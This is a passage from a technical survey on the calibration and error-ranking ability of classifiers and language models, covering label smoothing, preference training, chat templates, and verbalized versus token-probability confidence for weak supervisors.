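Label smoothing changes the training target instead. With ten classes and a smoothing strength of 0.1, the network trains towards a probability of 0.91 for the labelled class and 0.01 for each of the others. This can also make a model underconfident. In Chen and colleagues' experiments with T5, label smoothing reduced expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.084 to 0.034 on natural language inference, but raised it from 0.049 to 0.068 on product reviews, where the model had 86% confidence at 91% accuracy.

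Zhu and colleagues asked whether such methods help detect errors. They trained four kinds of image network on CIFAR-10 and computed AUROC from softmax confidence. Mixup, the third remedy in the table, trains on blends of two images and their labels.

| Network | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Mixup | Label smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet110 | 0.908 | 0.907 | 0.869 | 0.819 |
| Wide ResNet | 0.932 | 0.919 | 0.912 | 0.853 |
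| DenseNet | 0.929 | 0.923 | 0.912 | 0.845 |
| ConvMixer | 0.920 | 0.913 | 0.903 | 0.860 |

Plain cross-entropy had the highest AUROC every time. Focal loss lowered AUROC slightly, in one case by an amount well within the variation between runs, but label smoothing lowered it by 0.06 to 0.09. A follow-up, *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024), reached the same conclusion about many popular calibration methods.

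Label smoothing did its harm among the most confident answers, so it would badly hurt a strict confidence filter but barely affect a loose one. At a cut-off that keeps 95% of the right answers, ResNet110 let through 45% of its errors with or without label smoothing. Averaged over all coverages, however, label smoothing raised the error rate among kept answers from 1.0% to 2.5%, while overall accuracy hardly differed.

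Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, confirmed this at a larger scale by training two kinds of network from scratch on ImageNet and varying only the smoothing strength. Stronger smoothing gave worse ranking. When they capped the error rate among the kept answers at 1%, every smoothed model had coverage close to zero. They also noticed that many of the accurate classifiers that ranked poorly in Galil and colleagues' survey had used label smoothing, which recipes tuned for accuracy often include by default, so it is a plausible part of the missing explanation.

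Why should smoothing disturb the order at all? A network that matched its smoothed targets perfectly would turn a true probability of 0.95 into 0.865 and one of 0.30 into 0.28, with the order intact. Real networks do not fit every item equally well, and Xia and colleagues looked at what smoothing does to the logits during training. Compared with cross-entropy, it adds an average downward push on the logit of the predicted class equal to

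$$\alpha\left(q - \frac{1}{K}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is the smoothing strength, $K$ the number of classes and $q$ the true probability that the prediction is right. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and ten classes, the push is 0.085 for a prediction that is right 95% of the time and 0.020 for one that is right 30% of the time. Smoothing holds back the reliable predictions about four times as hard as the doubtful ones, so some errors overtake correct answers. ECE can still improve, because average confidence comes down.

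Zhu and colleagues improved calibration and error detection together by steering training towards flat minima, where the weights can shift a little without much increase in the loss. For networks already trained with label smoothing, Xia and colleagues found that rescaling each item's logits by their overall size recovers much of the lost ability to rank correct predictions above errors. Anyone who downloads a small classifier to use as a supervisor would benefit from checking whether it was trained with label smoothing.

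### Supervisors trained for one or two epochs

Most of these experiments use much longer training than weak-to-strong studies do. Burns and colleagues trained their supervisors for two epochs on language tasks, five on chess and one on preference comparisons.

In the first epoch, every item is new to the model, so its loss on each item is a fair sample of its loss on new data, and training pushes towards calibration as the theory of proper losses describes. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore expect supervised fine-tuning with cross-entropy to preserve calibration, as pretraining does. From the second epoch onwards, the model has already been trained on the labels, and the push to inflate margins gradually outweighs the push towards calibration.

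The limited evidence on short training suggests that it leaves classifiers fairly well calibrated. Burns and colleagues describe their weak labels as typically well calibrated, Yao and colleagues' smallest supervisors had ECEs below 0.05, and LLaMA2-7B had an ECE of 0.040 after about two passes over BoolQ. But a short run can also end in Chen and colleagues' first phase, where ECE fluctuates, and Llama3-8B's confidence began to exceed its accuracy after only 200 steps on questions it could already answer. A small supervisor should be less prone to overconfidence because it can answer fewer of the questions before training and has less capacity to memorise the answers, but this is an extrapolation from larger models and image networks.

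Ranking is less settled. *Confident in a Confidence Score* (2026) fine-tuned language models for ten epochs and measured after each one how much of the possible gain from rejecting low-confidence answers a confidence score achieved, where 0 means no better than random rejection and 1 means a perfect order. The paper calls this calibration, but it is a measure of ranking. The largest drop from one epoch to the next was 0.29, and the best confidence score could depend on the number of epochs. A drop that large was not typical, but it shows that an audit of a supervisor after one epoch may not hold after two. Measuring ECE and AUROC on the held-out half at every checkpoint would take little extra compute or labelling, since the supervisor is small and every audit uses the same labels.

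## Before-and-after studies of preference training

Someone who fine-tunes a supervisor can audit it at every checkpoint, but many small labellers are chat models that people download and prompt after the developer has finished training them. Developers turn a base model into a chat model through instruction tuning, which is supervised training on example requests and answers, and usually preference training or reinforcement learning as well. They often publish both the base and chat models, so researchers can compare their confidence on the same questions.

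### Base models and their chat versions

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect widely known. On part of MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, GPT-4's ECE rose from 0.007 before post-training (all training after pretraining) to 0.074 after it. The second figure looks small partly because OpenAI counted the model's confidence in all four options. A model that is always certain and gets 20% of such questions wrong has a top-label ECE of 0.20 but an all-option ECE of only 0.10, because most of the options it rejects are wrong.

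GPT-4 is much larger than a typical weak supervisor, but small models change in the same direction. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe, 2026) compared three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on three multiple-choice datasets. The ECE of the answer probabilities was higher after instruction tuning in all nine comparisons. On MMLU it rose from 0.044 to 0.213 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 0.012 to 0.223 for Mistral-7B and from 0.005 to 0.059 for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen's accuracy barely changed (71.8% before, 71.7% after), so nearly all of its change was in confidence. On easy school science questions, no model's ECE rose by more than 0.044.

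### Preference collapse

Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, attribute the loss of calibration to preference collapse. Preference training uses pairs of replies from which an annotator has chosen one. If 70% of people would choose reply A over reply B, a model that matched them would give A 70% of the probability it divides between the two. After training, A's share is typically higher and can approach 100%. A dataset usually records one choice per pair, so DPO's loss keeps falling as the model favors the chosen reply more strongly. Xiao and colleagues argue that the collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts most of its probability on one letter whether or not that letter is right.

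Their remedy, calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), is ordinary supervised fine-tuning with a proper loss. They trained four aligned models for five epochs on 3,000 exam questions with true answers, using cross-entropy on the correct letter. They left out an explicit penalty on calibration error because it made little difference. A second version, regularised CFT, includes the penalty and also trains on the text of the questions. The table gives ECE and accuracy on 2,000 other questions from the same datasets.

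| Model | Aligned | Temperature scaling (ECE only) | CFT | Regularised CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 / 62.3% | 0.113 | 0.024 / 64.1% | 0.090 / 83.4% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 / 43.4% | 0.060 | 0.038 / 44.8% | 0.047 / 60.2% |
| Olmo2-7B | 0.156 / 62.1% | 0.067 | 0.054 / 66.1% | 0.099 / 85.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 / 63.3% | 0.080 | 0.065 / 65.1% | 0.098 / 83.0% |

With CFT, the four models' ECE fell from 14.22–20.10% to 2.39–6.51%, and accuracy rose slightly. The starting values are not typical of chat models, because Xiao and colleagues chose these four for their poor calibration and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B, which was decently calibrated in their tests. On a dataset not used in fine-tuning, CFT still beat the aligned models, but temperature scaling did slightly better than CFT for two of the four.

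Regularised CFT raised accuracy by 17 to 23 points on the familiar datasets but by only 2 to 8 on the unfamiliar one, and its ECE was higher than plain CFT's in every familiar test. Xiao and colleagues explain this with two regimes, separated by the highest accuracy a perfectly calibrated model can reach. A model below that accuracy is in the calibratable regime, where training can remove calibration error without lowering accuracy. A model above it is in the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error is unavoidable.

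It would be a mistake to read that boundary as a mathematical limit.

Any labeller can be made perfectly calibrated, and at least as accurate as before, by replacing its probabilities for each letter it chooses with the true frequencies of the four letters among the items where it chose that letter. An accurate model therefore never has to give up correct labels to become calibrated, and the trade-off in the experiment must come from the way the models were trained. The drawback of the replacement is that all labels with the same letter then share one confidence, as supervisor A's do. Training on the calibration penalty alone produced near-zero ECE but only 25% accuracy, the level of random guessing.

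### Short answers, sentences and step-by-step reasoning

Labellers also write free-form answers. Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on two sets of mathematics problems, one school-level and one mostly competition-level, and two sets of factual questions, one of trivia and one harder. They tested base and instruction-tuned models, which answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after writing out intermediate steps (chain-of-thought reasoning). Every prompt contained five solved examples.

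Base models were reliably calibrated only when they answered in a phrase or a sentence. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated in all three answer styles, usually because they were overconfident.

Chain of thought had a different effect on base models, which became underconfident in mathematics. Confidence here is again agreement among 50 sampled answers. Suppose that on every problem 30 of the 50 answers are correct and the other 20 are spread across different wrong answers. The most common answer is then always correct, but its confidence is only 0.6, so a cut-off of 0.9 would discard every label even though all of them are correct. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned step by step were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the harder ones, so an audit on easy problems could wrongly suggest that a model is underconfident on hard ones too.

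### What causes the overconfidence?

Preference training often relies on a reward model, which scores replies in place of human judges. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested whether such models favour confident wording. They made two copies of each reply and appended a random confidence score to each copy, between 7 and 10 for one and between 0 and 3 for the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when people had rejected the reply.

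To test the suspected cause, Leng and colleagues retrained a reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good replies and low stated confidence on bad ones, then used it in PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Compared with ordinary PPO, this lowered Llama3-8B's ECE on school mathematics by 6.44 points and raised accuracy by 2.73. A control with the same kind of prompts but the old reward model was less well calibrated. These results are good evidence about verbalized confidence, but they don't explain why the probabilities of answer letters become extreme, because the reward depends only on the text.

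Dropping a proper objective could explain both. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models from one lineage: the base model Mistral-7B, a version with supervised instruction tuning, and a version with DPO on top. The DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, and the other two, both trained with cross-entropy, were better calibrated. Most other comparisons can't separate the effects of these stages, because the published chat models have been through several kinds of training. One lineage is weak evidence, though, and Vicuna is a possible counterexample. Xiao and colleagues list it as trained with RLHF, but its developers describe only supervised fine-tuning on conversations, and its ECE was 0.142. Cross-entropy training on conversations may not ensure calibration on exam questions.

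*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) reports that existing models were underconfident when judging scientific hypotheses, and that post-training on proper scoring rules substantially improved both calibration and ranking. Calibration held up in a new scientific domain, but ranking did not. A supervisor trained this way could therefore give calibrated probabilities on unfamiliar data and still be poor at separating correct labels from incorrect ones.

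A third explanation is the way models are graded. Most benchmarks give "I don't know" a zero, the same score as a wrong answer, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, following Kalai and colleagues, argue that developers who optimise for such scores reward confident guesses. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program checks each answer, usually has the same scoring rule. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that RLVR gives models an incentive to guess and can concentrate most of their probability on single outputs. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, found that RLVR made models too confident in wrong answers. They prove that the gradients for accuracy and for calibration conflict. Their method separates the two objectives, and in mathematics and programming it matched the accuracy of a standard RLVR algorithm with much less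 overconfidence.

Rewarding calibration alone is no solution. Suppose an answer is right with probability $p$ and the penalty is the squared error of the stated confidence. Squared error is proper, so the best confidence to state is $p$, and the expected reward is then

$$-p(1-p)$$

The maximum expected score for an answer with probability $p$ of being right is $-p(1-p)$. This is 0 when the answer is certainly right or certainly wrong, so an absurd answer with a stated confidence of 0 gets the highest possible score. Adding one point for a right answer changes the maximum to $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which increases with accuracy. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives general conditions under which a reward encourages both accuracy and calibration.

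### The chat template

Chat models normally receive questions inside a template that marks the turns of the user and the assistant. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, separated its effect from that of the training by also giving the tuned models plain prompts. These are their results on MMLU:

| Model | ECE, base | ECE, tuned, no template | ECE, tuned, with template | Accuracy, base and tuned with template |
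|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 62.8%, 69.1% |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 74.0%, 79.3% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 67.7%, 73.0% |
| Qwen3 (30B) | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 81.4%, 83.2% |
| Gemma 3 (4B) | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 49.5%, 58.1% |
| Gemma 3 (27B) | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 73.0%, 74.5% |

On average, tuning added 13.1 points to ECE and the template added another 2.7. Leaving out the template would remove about a sixth of this combined increase but lower accuracy by about one point. In each family, the smaller tuned model has the higher ECE. The 4-billion-parameter Gemma's ECE is about equal to its error rate, as expected for a model that assigns almost 100% confidence to nearly every answer.

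The template matters more when the model assesses an existing answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked tuned models whether an answer was correct and measured the probability of "true". On average, the models were 15.8 points more confident in the same answer when it appeared in the assistant's turn than when it appeared in the user's, and ECE was 9.8 points higher. Someone using a chat model to check its own labels can therefore reduce overconfidence by presenting each label as the user's suggestion, though this does not necessarily improve the ranking.

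### Contrary findings and a different kind of calibration

*Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) tested eight pairs of base and tuned models on sorting requests by what the user wants, and found that tuning made calibration worse in five pairs and better in three. Qwen2.5-7B's ECE fell from 0.173 to 0.066, but it had risen almost fivefold in Proskurina and colleagues' MMLU test. The intent study used no solved examples and only an approximate confidence measure for free text, and either could put a base model at a disadvantage. Without examples, a base model may not produce a label in the expected form, because it just continues the text.

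*Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that Llama 2's base version was well calibrated on individual phrasings of a question, while the chat version's answers depended more on the phrasing. *Unveiling Uncertainty* (2024) found that fine-tuning had no consistent effect on calibration in models that take images as well as text.

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) studies entropy calibration, which compares how uncertain a model is while generating text (its entropy) with its average log loss on human text. On continuations of up to 1,024 tokens, base models had too much entropy, and the excess grew as the text got longer and errors accumulated. Instruction tuning reduced entropy but increased log loss, and the largest tuned models had too little entropy. These results don't contradict the evidence that base models are well calibrated, because entropy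 calibration doesn't involve right and wrong labels. A base model can be well calibrated on one-word answers and still lose coherence over a page, which matters only if the labels are long texts.

### Does confidence still rank the labels?

There is much less evidence on AUROC before and after preference training. Leng and colleagues compared the two directly and found that ordinary PPO generally improved accuracy but raised the ECE and lowered the AUROC of verbalized confidence. The lower AUROC means the scores became worse at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, which is more than a change in their scale.

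The broadest data on softmax confidence come from *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024), which tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets. The study averaged AUROC over datasets, which avoids the inflation from pooling easy and hard tasks. Most models were overconfident, but their confidence usually still ranked right answers above wrong ones. AUROC rose with accuracy (a correlation of 0.83), but calibration error had no clear relationship with accuracy.

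These results are less encouraging for weak supervisors than for strong ones. GPT-4 Turbo reached an AUROC of 0.855 and Llama 3 8B reached 0.712, but Llama 2 7B reached only 0.573 and Falcon 7B 0.518, barely above chance. An individual model's accuracy also doesn't reliably predict its AUROC. Mixtral answered 69% of questions correctly with an AUROC of 0.616, while Yi 6B answered 52% correctly with an AUROC of 0.668. Plaut and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning distorts the information in the probabilities without erasing it. They tested no base models, so they can show that some information remains but not how much was lost.

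*The Alignment Tax* (2026) similarly concludes that RLHF squeezes a model's entropy values into a narrow range and destroys calibration, but preserves the order of those values. However, the paper's confidence score based on token entropy had an AUROC of only 0.599, with an ECE of 0.182. Recalibration lowered the ECE to 0.021, but the Brier score was then 0.247, hardly better than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 0.5 would give. The recalibrated score therefore resembled supervisor A.

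### Choosing a base or a chat model as labeller

For a filter that keeps a fixed share of the labels, the chat model's higher ECE doesn't matter and its higher accuracy helps, but worse ranking can cancel that advantage. Suppose the scores of right and wrong labels follow two normal distributions with the same spread. If a base model has 65% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.75, about 82% of the labels in its top-scoring half are correct. The figure is about the same for a chat model with 70% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.70. In the top tenth, the base model is slightly ahead, with 92% correct against 91%. Differences of this size are plausible in either direction, so both versions are worth auditing at the intended coverage.

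A base model that is prompted with a few solved examples and gives short answers is a better starting point than a preference-trained model for soft labels, fixed confidence cut-offs and estimates of purity without true labels. The choice matters less if a few thousand true labels are available, because supervised fine-tuning on the task restored much of the calibration of Xiao and colleagues' aligned models.

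The base and chat versions of a model can also be used together. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) uses a base model's confidence to recalibrate a chat model without true labels, while the answers still come from the chat model. The base model can be larger than the chat model, and the paper uses a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model for post-trained Qwen2.5 models of every size. Items on which the two models disagree need care, because the base model's confidence then refers to a different answer.

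## Comparisons of token probabilities with verbalized confidence

Users can ask a chat model to state its confidence in words or digits, which is rarely an option with a base model. This is convenient when a commercial service hides its model's token probabilities. Researchers have compared the two kinds of score since 2022 and disagree about which is better, partly because "token probability" can mean several different scores.

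### Four ways to score one label

For a multiple-choice label, the usual token score is the probability of the chosen letter, renormalised over the letters on offer:

$$c = \frac{P(\text{chosen letter})}{\sum_{k} P(\text{letter } k)}$$

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.30, B 0.05, C 0.03 and D 0.02, and the other 0.60 goes to tokens such as "The" that would begin a sentence. The confidence in A is 0.30 before renormalising over the four options and 0.75 after.

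For a longer answer $y_1, \dots, y_T$ to a question $x$, the length-normalised log-probability is

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

and $e^{\bar{\ell}}$ is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Compare a two-token answer with probabilities of 0.7 and 0.7 and a four-token answer with 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9. The total probabilities are 0.49 and 0.36, which puts the short answer first, but the normalised scores are 0.70 and 0.78, which puts the long one first. The drawback of normalising is that easy tokens can hide a doubtful one. If the 0.5 belongs to the year in an answer about a date, it may be the only token that matters. A geometric mean is also not the probability of any event, so there is no particular reason to expect it to match accuracy.

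Kadavath and colleagues avoid the problem of wording by asking the model a second question. They put the model's own answer into a new prompt as a proposed answer, offer the options "True" and "False", and use the probability of "True" as the confidence. This takes another pass through the model. Without solved examples in the prompt, the score was poorly calibrated and typically near 50%. Examples improved calibration more than AUROC. Listing five sampled answers before asking about one of them improved the score on short answers, but helped less on code and worked mathematics.

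Verbalized confidence can be a number or a phrase such as "almost certain", given either in the same reply as the answer or in response to a follow-up question.

The choice of score can greatly change the ECE, even for a single model. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. The ECE was 0.32 to 0.34 for the "True" probability, 0.38 for the length-averaged log-probability, and 0.58 for the summed log-probability.

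### Early results with large models

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, fine-tuned GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, to write a confidence after its answers to arithmetic questions. The training set held about 10,000 additions and subtractions, and the target confidence was GPT-3's accuracy on that type of problem. They then tested it on two other kinds of question:

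| Score | Brier score, several right answers | Brier score, multiplication and division |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized, after fine-tuning | 0.220 | 0.155 |
| Log-probability of the answer | 0.374 | 0.104 |
| Probability of "True", after fine-tuning | 0.337 | 0.117 |
| Constant confidence | 0.341 | 0.153 |

Verbalized confidence did best only where a question had several right answers, such as "Name any prime number below 208". A model may spread its probability over many correct answers, so each gets a low probability. A labeller choosing among fixed classes doesn't have this problem. Its case is closer to the last column, where verbalized confidence did no better than a constant.

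In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five chat models without fine-tuning them: ChatGPT, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama-2-70B-Chat. The questions came from TriviaQA (trivia), SciQ (science exams) and TruthfulQA (common misconceptions). Asking a model for one answer and its probability gave a lower ECE than using the model's own probabilities in 12 of the 15 model-dataset pairs. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, asking reduced ECE from 0.078 to 0.024.

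Tian and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of purity against coverage, which is more relevant to filtering. On this measure, the verbalized score did better in only 8 of the 15 comparisons, 4 of them on TruthfulQA. Asking ChatGPT for four guesses instead of one, each with a probability, cut its ECE on science questions from 0.234 to 0.065 but raised the area only from 0.744 to 0.763.

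Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023) reported less encouraging results in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*. They asked five models to give answers and confidences on eight datasets, covering arithmetic, common sense, law and ethics. Most stated confidences were between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of 5. GPT-4 did best, with an average ECE of 0.180 and an AUROC of 0.627, compared with 0.461 and 0.525 for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna.

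In a smaller comparison, scores computed from token probabilities reached an AUROC of 0.605, against 0.522 for verbalized confidence. Xiong and colleagues call this gap narrow, although the AUROC for verbalized confidence is barely above chance.

### Comparisons from 2026

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared token probabilities with verbalized confidence in GPT-4o, whose parameter count is undisclosed, and three other models with at least 27 billion parameters each. Each model answered 1,000 factual questions with four options. In a separate pass, it was shown its own answer and chose one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The token score was the probability of the chosen option, after temperature scaling fitted on 1,000 other questions.

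| Model | Token ECE, raw | Token ECE, scaled | Verbalized ECE, raw | Verbalized ECE, recalibrated | AUROC, token (scaled) | AUROC, verbalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.388 | 0.033 | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.631 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4o | 0.257 | 0.037 | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.746 | 0.546 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.242 | 0.107 | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.681 | 0.559 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.290 | 0.079 | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.703 | 0.604 |

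The headline comparison of ECE, 0.16 to 0.27 for verbalized confidence against 0.03 to 0.11 for token confidence, favours token confidence because only the token score was scaled using labelled data. When both scores are raw, verbalized confidence has the lower ECE in three of the four models. When verbalized confidence is also adjusted using labelled data, through isotonic regression (a fitted curve that never decreases), its ECE falls to between 0.001 and 0.032, lower than the scaled token score's in every model.

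That still doesn't make it a good filter. The verbalized AUROCs are all lower, and no increasing map can raise them. For GPT-4o, which answered 63.7% of the questions correctly, AUROCs of 0.746 and 0.546 correspond to purities of about 80% and 67% in the top half, if right and wrong labels have normally distributed scores with equal spread. (Kumaran and colleagues treat the raw token score's AUROC as identical to the scaled one's. With more than two options a temperature can reorder items, so the two may differ somewhat.)

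For small models, the token score is better even without a fitted temperature, at least on hard questions. Karmakar and Chatterjee compared both scores on MMLU-Pro, where their five main models had accuracies of 16% to 29%:

| Model | Token ECE | Verbalized ECE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.497 | 0.783 | 0.286 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.315 | 0.673 | 0.358 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.192 | 0.608 | 0.416 |
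| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.085 | 0.625 | 0.540 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.125 | 0.707 | 0.582 |

The average verbalized confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. When Karmakar and Chatterjee asked for a percentage instead of a decimal, every model remained overconfident. On easier tasks, such as sorting news by topic, the verbalized score usually had an ECE close to that of the token probabilities, or lower.

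These figures measure only calibration. The most direct evidence on ranking in a small model comes from *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026), which scored the same 1,000 trivia answers from Gemma 3 4B in several ways. Verbalized confidence had an AUROC of 0.554. The entropy of the model's distribution over the first answer token, which is high when many tokens are plausible, had one of 0.701.

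### Ceiling values and the ties they create

Small models' verbalized confidence is poor at ranking labels by correctness, largely because so many labels get the same value. Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, asked seven models 524 trivia questions each and told them to add a confidence from 0 to 100. On average, 91.7% of the stated values were 95 or higher, and every model had at least 72% in that range. AUROC ranged from 0.527 to 0.683, and this modest ranking ability depended mostly on the few answers below the ceiling. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* reports similar crowding, with 13,121 of 15,000 responses to a similar prompt stating 90 or more.

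Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 items, gets 700 right, and states 95% confidence, its highest score, on 920 of them. Of the other 80 labels, 60 are wrong, so 680 of the 920 are right, or 73.9%. A filter that keeps the most confident half or tenth of the pool has to choose at random among those 920, so on average 73.9% of the labels it keeps will also be right. Even if all 80 lower-scoring labels were wrong, that share would rise only to 76.1%. If confidence ranked every right label above every wrong one, the top half would be 100% right.

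Recalibration cannot break these ties, just as it could not with supervisor A's constant 0.70. It can turn the 95% into 74%, which nearly eliminates the calibration error but leaves the 920 labels exactly as hard to tell apart. Xiong and colleagues found an extreme case in which GPT-4, reasoning step by step through school mathematics problems, stated 100% confidence in every answer and got 93.6% right. Its ECE was fairly low at 0.064, but its AUROC had to be 0.5 because every answer had the same stated confidence.

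Breaking ties between answers with the same verbalized confidence requires more information than the stated value. For example, one can average the possible confidence values, weighted by the model's probability of writing each, instead of recording only the most likely one. Lin and colleagues did this when they gave GPT-3 examples in the prompt instead of fine-tuning it. Two answers that both come with "95%" can then get different scores, but this method requires the token probabilities that verbalized confidence was supposed to make unnecessary.

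Changing the scale isn't a reliable fix either. Cacioli also tried ten verbal categories, and five of the seven models almost stopped answering the trivia questions, with accuracies of 0.2% to 4.2%. Kumaran and colleagues used a similar ten-class scale without this problem, but they used larger models and asked for the confidence after the answer, in a separate pass.

### Why the findings differ

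Tian and colleagues estimated "model probabilities" by sampling ten answers per question and taking the share that agreed with the most common one, because most of the services they used did not provide token probabilities. Their verbalized scores had the lower ECE in all 15 comparisons, even after temperature scaling of both scores, whereas scaling reversed the order in three of Kumaran and colleagues' models. The sampling method matters here because when all ten samples agree, the estimated probability is 1 and stays 1 at any temperature, while scaling can lower a real token probability of 0.97.

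For raw scores from large models, the older and newer results are fairly consistent. Tian and colleagues found verbalized confidence better calibrated in most cases, and so did Kumaran and colleagues. The results disagree when one study fits a temperature to genuine token probabilities, or reports ranking where another reports ECE. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) makes the general point that which score looks better can depend on the measurement, even when the answers are the same.

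Model size is another likely cause. The four models for which verbalized confidence had the clearest advantage in 2023 were commercial, and the advantage was less consistent for the 70-billion-parameter Llama. Xiong and colleagues found better verbalized scores in more capable models, and *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found that larger models' stated confidence changed less with the wording of the request. These comparisons don't separate the effect of size from that of training, because the models also come from different developers.

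Task difficulty can produce a gap in calibration between the two methods even when the model stays the same. Stated confidence of around 90% looks well calibrated on a task with 90% accuracy but badly calibrated on MMLU-Pro. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) gives a clear example with translated exam questions. In English, seven models had an ECE of 0.231 by both methods, but in African languages ECE was 0.561 for verbalized confidence and 0.429 for token probabilities. Token probabilities also became overconfident, but less so, presumably because they could still fall when the model was unsure.

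The prompt also affects these comparisons. Asking for several guesses lowered ECE in many of Tian and colleagues' tests. Cacioli used a minimal request, so the ceiling he measured may not be the best those small models can do. Asking for confidence can also change the answer, so *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* checks each prompt's confidence against the answers given under that prompt.

### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

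Small models may still contain better information than their poor verbalized scores. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for it in the activations of Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one linear probe to predict how often a model answers a question correctly over 50 attempts and another to predict the confidence it states. Both probes worked, but in the Qwen base model their directions were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine below 0.04 in every layer.

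A cosine that small is weaker evidence of separation than it looks, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually almost perpendicular. Two probes with perpendicular weights can also make correlated predictions if the activations are correlated. Miao and Ungar's intervention is more persuasive. Adding a multiple of a confidence direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations moved its average stated confidence on MMLU from 19% to 88%.

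They also found that when the model only rated its chance of answering correctly, the directions for high confidence and high accuracy were weakly aligned in later layers, with a cosine of up to 0.26. When it also solved the problem in the same reply, the two directions opposed each other, with a cosine as low as −0.63. This is a reason to ask for the confidence in a separate call.

Kumaran and colleagues found that activations in Gemma 3 27B just before the answer predicted both the token score and the verbalized score, and that much of the information they carried about one score was not contained in the other. Across their four models, the two scores correlated at only 0.32 to 0.43. A verbalized score might therefore add information to a token score, but these results don't establish that it helps find errors. A probe for correctness on the same Gemma activations reached an AUROC of just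 0.59, whereas the best probe in Cacioli's smaller Gemma reached 0.837 on trivia.

### Training a model to state its confidence

If a model has information about whether its answers are right, training might help it use that information when it states its confidence. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, used reinforcement learning with a reward of one point for a right answer, minus the squared error of the stated confidence. On factual questions, ECE fell from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

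The Brier score is lower than the 0.230 that a constant confidence equal to the new accuracy would get, so training did more than lower confidence overall. The trained confidence must vary usefully between questions to some extent, though part of that could come from differences between easy and hard datasets.

Other attempts have improved calibration alone. Wang and colleagues, whose calibration reward lowered ECE without raising AUROC, trace the problem to the values a model writes before training. In three small reasoning models, fewer than 5% of stated confidences were below 0.5. Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model produces. If it writes "30%" with probability $\pi$, the training signal for that value is proportional to $\pi$:

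$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta} = \pi\,(u - J)$$

Here $\eta$ is the logit of "30%", $u$ is its expected reward and $J$ is the average reward over all values. Training barely changes the logit of a value that appears once in a thousand replies, however high its expected reward.

To address this, they first apply supervised fine-tuning. The target confidence for each reply is the average of the model's success rate on the question over 50 attempts and the reply's correctness (1 or 0). If 20 of the 50 attempts succeed, a correct reply gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. They sample equal numbers of replies for each target value, and train on the reasoning only in correct replies so that the model does not learn from bad solutions. Across 16 benchmarks and five reinforcement learning methods, this improved calibration and AUROC at similar accuracy.

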